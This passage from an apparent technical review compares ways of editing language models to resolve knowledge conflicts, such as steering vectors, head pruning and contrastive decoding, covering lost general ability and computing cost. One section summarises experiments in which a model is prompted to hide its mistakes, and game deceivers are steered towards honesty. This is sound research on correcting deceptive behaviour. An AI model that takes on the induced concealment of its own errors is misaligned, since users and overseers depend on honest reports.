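The method is less good at predicting the size of an effect. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours, out of 67, that the probes could recognise well. Human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of the fifteen main behaviours they checked. The forecasts can help decide what to test first, but they get the direction wrong in a quarter of the flagged cases, which is too often to replace the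 tests.

### A 16-point loss on a large model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (April 2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found both heavy and light losses in the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to hide its own mistakes, then tried to restore honest answers by steering. They also prompted it to be dismissive and steered it towards compassion.

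The comparison covers three edits, all of which use the projection $t = x\cdot\hat{v}$, which measures how far an activation $x$ lies along the honesty direction $\hat{v}$. A classifier supplies a boundary $t_0$ between honest and dishonest activations.

- The fixed edit adds the same vector to every token.
- The target edit moves every token below the boundary to one chosen value, adding $(t^{*} - t)\,\hat{v}$. The target $t^{*}$ is the honest average plus $c$ standard deviations.
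- The mirror edit moves a token in proportion to its distance below the boundary, adding $2c\,(t_0 - t)\,\hat{v}$.

The honesty and coherence scores below run from 0 to 100. MMLU scores are percentages.

| Edit | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU, steered to honesty | MMLU, steered to compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | 75 | 89 | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
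| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The target edit lowered the MMLU score by 16 points because many neutral tokens, such as those in exam questions, fell below the honesty boundary, so the method treated them as dishonest and moved them a long way. The mirror edit did less damage, as an invented example shows. In it, the boundary is at 0, the honest average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dishonest average is −1. The table shows how far each edit moves a token at the coefficients used for honesty (4 for the fixed and mirror edits, 36 for the target edit).

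| Token's position | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (dishonest) | 8 | 5.6 | 8 |
| −0.1 (neutral) | 8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 (above the boundary) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The mirror edit barely moves the neutral token, while the target edit moves it almost as far as it moves the dishonest one. The mirror edit therefore protected general ability, but it also restored the least honesty. On Qwen3.6-27B, the other model in the study, the target edit did not cause the same loss of ability, so the damage depends on where a model's neutral tokens fall.

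The coherence score gave little warning of the lost knowledge, because text can read well even when the model has lost access to much of what it learned. Herbster and colleagues accepted settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, and the target edit passed, scoring 87 against a normal 95. The reverse also happens in long conversations. When the fixed edit steered towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. A test of single answers would have missed this increase.

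A loss of general ability can be mistaken for a successful fix. In Among Us, a game in which some players must deceive the others, steering the deceivers towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target edit and to 80% with the mirror edit. The paper attributes this to honesty rather than weaker play, on the grounds that the edits caused no measurable loss of ability. The MMLU result for the target edit contradicts that claim, so some of the extra wins with that edit may have come from the deceivers playing worse.

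### One edited token or all of them

The tests of key-path steering are the most relevant because the method was built for knowledge conflicts. Zhang and colleagues ran MMLU with their usual edit to the last prompt token and again with every token edited. They also compared their method with SpARE, which steers with many more features. The accuracies are in per cent, with features chosen on NQ-Swap.

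| Model and method | MMLU, last token | MMLU, all tokens | GSM8K, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 64.1 | 64.1 | 38.2 |
| SpARE | 64.1 | 24.2 | 32.0 |
| Key path | 64.1 | 63.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 64.4 | 64.4 | 40.9 |
| SpARE | 64.3 | 26.3 | 36.7 |
| Key path | 64.3 | 63.5 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unmodified | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.6 |
| SpARE | 68.9 | 23.0 | 55.4 |
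| Key path | 69.6 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

Editing every token with SpARE reduced all three models to about the level of guessing, and they began to produce fragments of web addresses. Editing one token barely changed MMLU scores. The loss therefore depends largely, but not entirely, on the number of edited tokens, since key-path steering lost less than a point on the Llama models even with every token edited. On Gemma it lost 9.5 points with these features and 2.5 with those chosen on MacNoise.

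Key-path steering lowered GSM8K scores by about 5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, even though it edited only one token. That edit can still affect a whole solution, because every later token can attend to the edited position. MMLU answers are a single letter, so the effect can't build up over the course of an answer, and a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that longer answers are unaffected.

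SpARE also reduced the ability it was meant to improve. FaithEval uses documents written to support false answers and counts an answer as correct if it follows the document. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.0% on this test without steering, 11% to 13% with SpARE and about 60% with key-path steering. The settings came from the simpler NQ-Swap and MacNoise sets, so a user who had tested SpARE only on those sets would have expected an improvement.

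### Stable scores and small tests

Another way to limit damage is to change an activation's direction without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the part of the activation that lies in a plane containing the behaviour's direction and leaves the rest unchanged. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point towards the behaviour.

They report strong control over refusals with minimal loss of general ability in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested general ability on short versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, with 100 examples each. A score of 70 out of 100 has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so scores can look mostly stable even when a model has lost several points. The result makes a collapse unlikely but doesn't rule out the losses that key-path steering caused on GSM8K. It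 also comes from steering refusals, rather than steering whether a model relies on its memory or a document.

### What head pruning leaves untested

The October 2026 study *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* shows that a model can lose most of its heads and still predict some text well. To find heads to prune, the method gives each head a learned on-off switch while the weights stay fixed. It minimises

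$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{pruned}} - L_{\text{original}}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of active heads})$$

where $L$ is the average loss on a sample of text and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours pruning. (During training, a smooth estimate replaces the exact number of heads.) The first term penalises any pruning that makes predictions worse.

The table shows results for GPT-2 XL after pruning based on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is $e^H$, so lower values mean better predictions. The last column gives the number of training passages for which the model, given 16 tokens, reproduced the next 16 exactly.

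| Condition | Heads left | Perplexity on WikiText | Passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 |
| Selected heads pruned | 471 | 9.16 | 315 |
| Random heads pruned | 471 | 146.82 | 140 |

Pruning heads at random, as a control, reduced the number of memorised passages the most, but only because the model could no longer write sensible text. That number alone therefore isn't enough to judge a fix. The paper also gives identical passage counts for the control on GPT-2 XL with 471 and with 642 heads left, probably because of a copying error. The perplexities differ and still support the choice of heads.

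Verbatim reproduction fell by 44% to 94% overall, but language modelling was scored only on the benchmark used to choose the heads, either WikiText or LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The test text was separate from the selection text but of the same kind, so an improvement in perplexity after removing 61% of the heads may mean that the pruned model has become specialised in that kind of text. Neither score shows whether the model can still answer factual questions or solve maths problems.

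This is a weak basis for judging heads pruned to settle knowledge conflicts. PH3 removes far fewer heads, but its selection method has no term that protects other abilities, and Gemma-2b lost 17 points on plain questions after the pruning. Someone who wants to use PH3 should run MMLU, GSM8K and plain factual questions with the exact heads pruned, then again with the same number of random heads pruned. If pruning the chosen heads lowers scores more, those heads are probably important for other abilities too.

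Across these cases, general ability fell least when the edit left ordinary inputs nearly unchanged or when the selection process penalised lost ability, and most when a strong edit reached every token, including those with nothing to correct. The studies differ in too many ways to fully separate the effects of strength, position and method. For knowledge conflicts, the most useful missing experiment would apply head edits, steering vectors and contrastive decoding to one model and score them all on the same general tests.

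### Counting the computing cost

The computation per token depends mainly on how many times the model has to run. Herbster and colleagues timed their edits on Llama 3.3 70B with four Nvidia H100 processors, generating one answer at a time. The unmodified model took 60.9 milliseconds per token, and with each of the three edits it took between 60.6 and 61.3. These differences are measurement noise, since a few operations on one layer take negligible time compared with a pass through 80 layers. Peak memory rose from 141.7 to 142.0 gigabytes. Herbster and colleagues did not measure performance with many requests running together, as they would on a busy service.

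A fix can also slow the model by making its answers longer. At high coefficients, the fixed edit towards compassion raised the average answer length from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. At an unchanged 60.6 milliseconds per token, the wait grows from 22 to 61 seconds, so time per answer is a better measure for users than time per token.

Context-aware decoding keeps one copy of the weights, but each of its two prompts needs its own cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. A 2,000-token prompt with a document needs 262 megabytes, and the 100-token question alone needs 13 megabytes. The extra memory is small, and the main overhead is the second pass. Running both prompts together can take less than twice as long as running one, because the processor reads the weights only once per step.

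Layer contrast needs no second pass, but it multiplies an activation by the output matrix for every candidate layer. In Llama 3.1 8B that matrix has about 525 million entries, and multiplying by it takes roughly 7% of the calculation in a full pass. Eight candidate layers would therefore add about half the calculation of a full pass. The running time should grow by a smaller proportion, because the processor can handle all eight layers together.

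Accept-or-Repair uses extra computing only when an answer fails its check. A repair requires generating an answer without the passage and a contrasted answer, which together take as much computing as three ordinary generations. A second attempt adds two more. If 20% of answers fail the check, the average is 1.6 to 2.0 generations of similar length per question, depending on how many repairs need a second attempt.

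Choosing the settings takes additional computing, once for each new model. Zhang and colleagues needed 3.89 hours on one Nvidia A100, and up to 36.5 gigabytes of memory, to find how the features in Gemma 2 9B influence each other. Trying every layer of an 80-layer model with five coefficients on 112 prompts would require generating 44,800 answers. Herbster and colleagues found the best layers in the middle of the network, so a search can start there.

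Herbster and colleagues measured the times and memory for steering vectors in the table below. The other entries are estimates based on each procedure.

| Method | Extra passes per token | Time per token | Extra memory while running | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer contrast (DoLa) | None, but one output-matrix product per candidate layer | Small increase | Small | Intermediate activations and output matrix |
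| PruneCD | One, skipping 3 to 8 layers of an 8B model | Up to about 1.9 times | A second cache | Control over which layers run |
| Context-aware decoding, AdaCAD, NWCAD, ARR | One, without the document | Up to about 2 times | A second, shorter cache | Logits for both prompts and control over the next token |
| Accept-or-Repair | None if the first answer passes, otherwise up to five more generations in total | Unchanged if the first answer passes | A second cache during repairs | As for context-aware decoding |
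| Head pruning or output scaling (PH3) | None | About unchanged | Almost none | Write access to head outputs |
| Attention or value scaling (RCA) | None | Small increase, more if it rules out fast attention code | Small | Write access inside the attention calculation |
| JuICE | One | Up to about 2 times | Saved outputs of up to 20 heads | Read and write access to head outputs |
| Steering vector | None | Measured: within about 1% | Measured: 0.3 GB on a 70B model | Write access to the residual stream |
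| Key-path steering | None | About unchanged | Small, because the autoencoders are needed only for selection | Write access to the residual stream, and trained autoencoders for selection |
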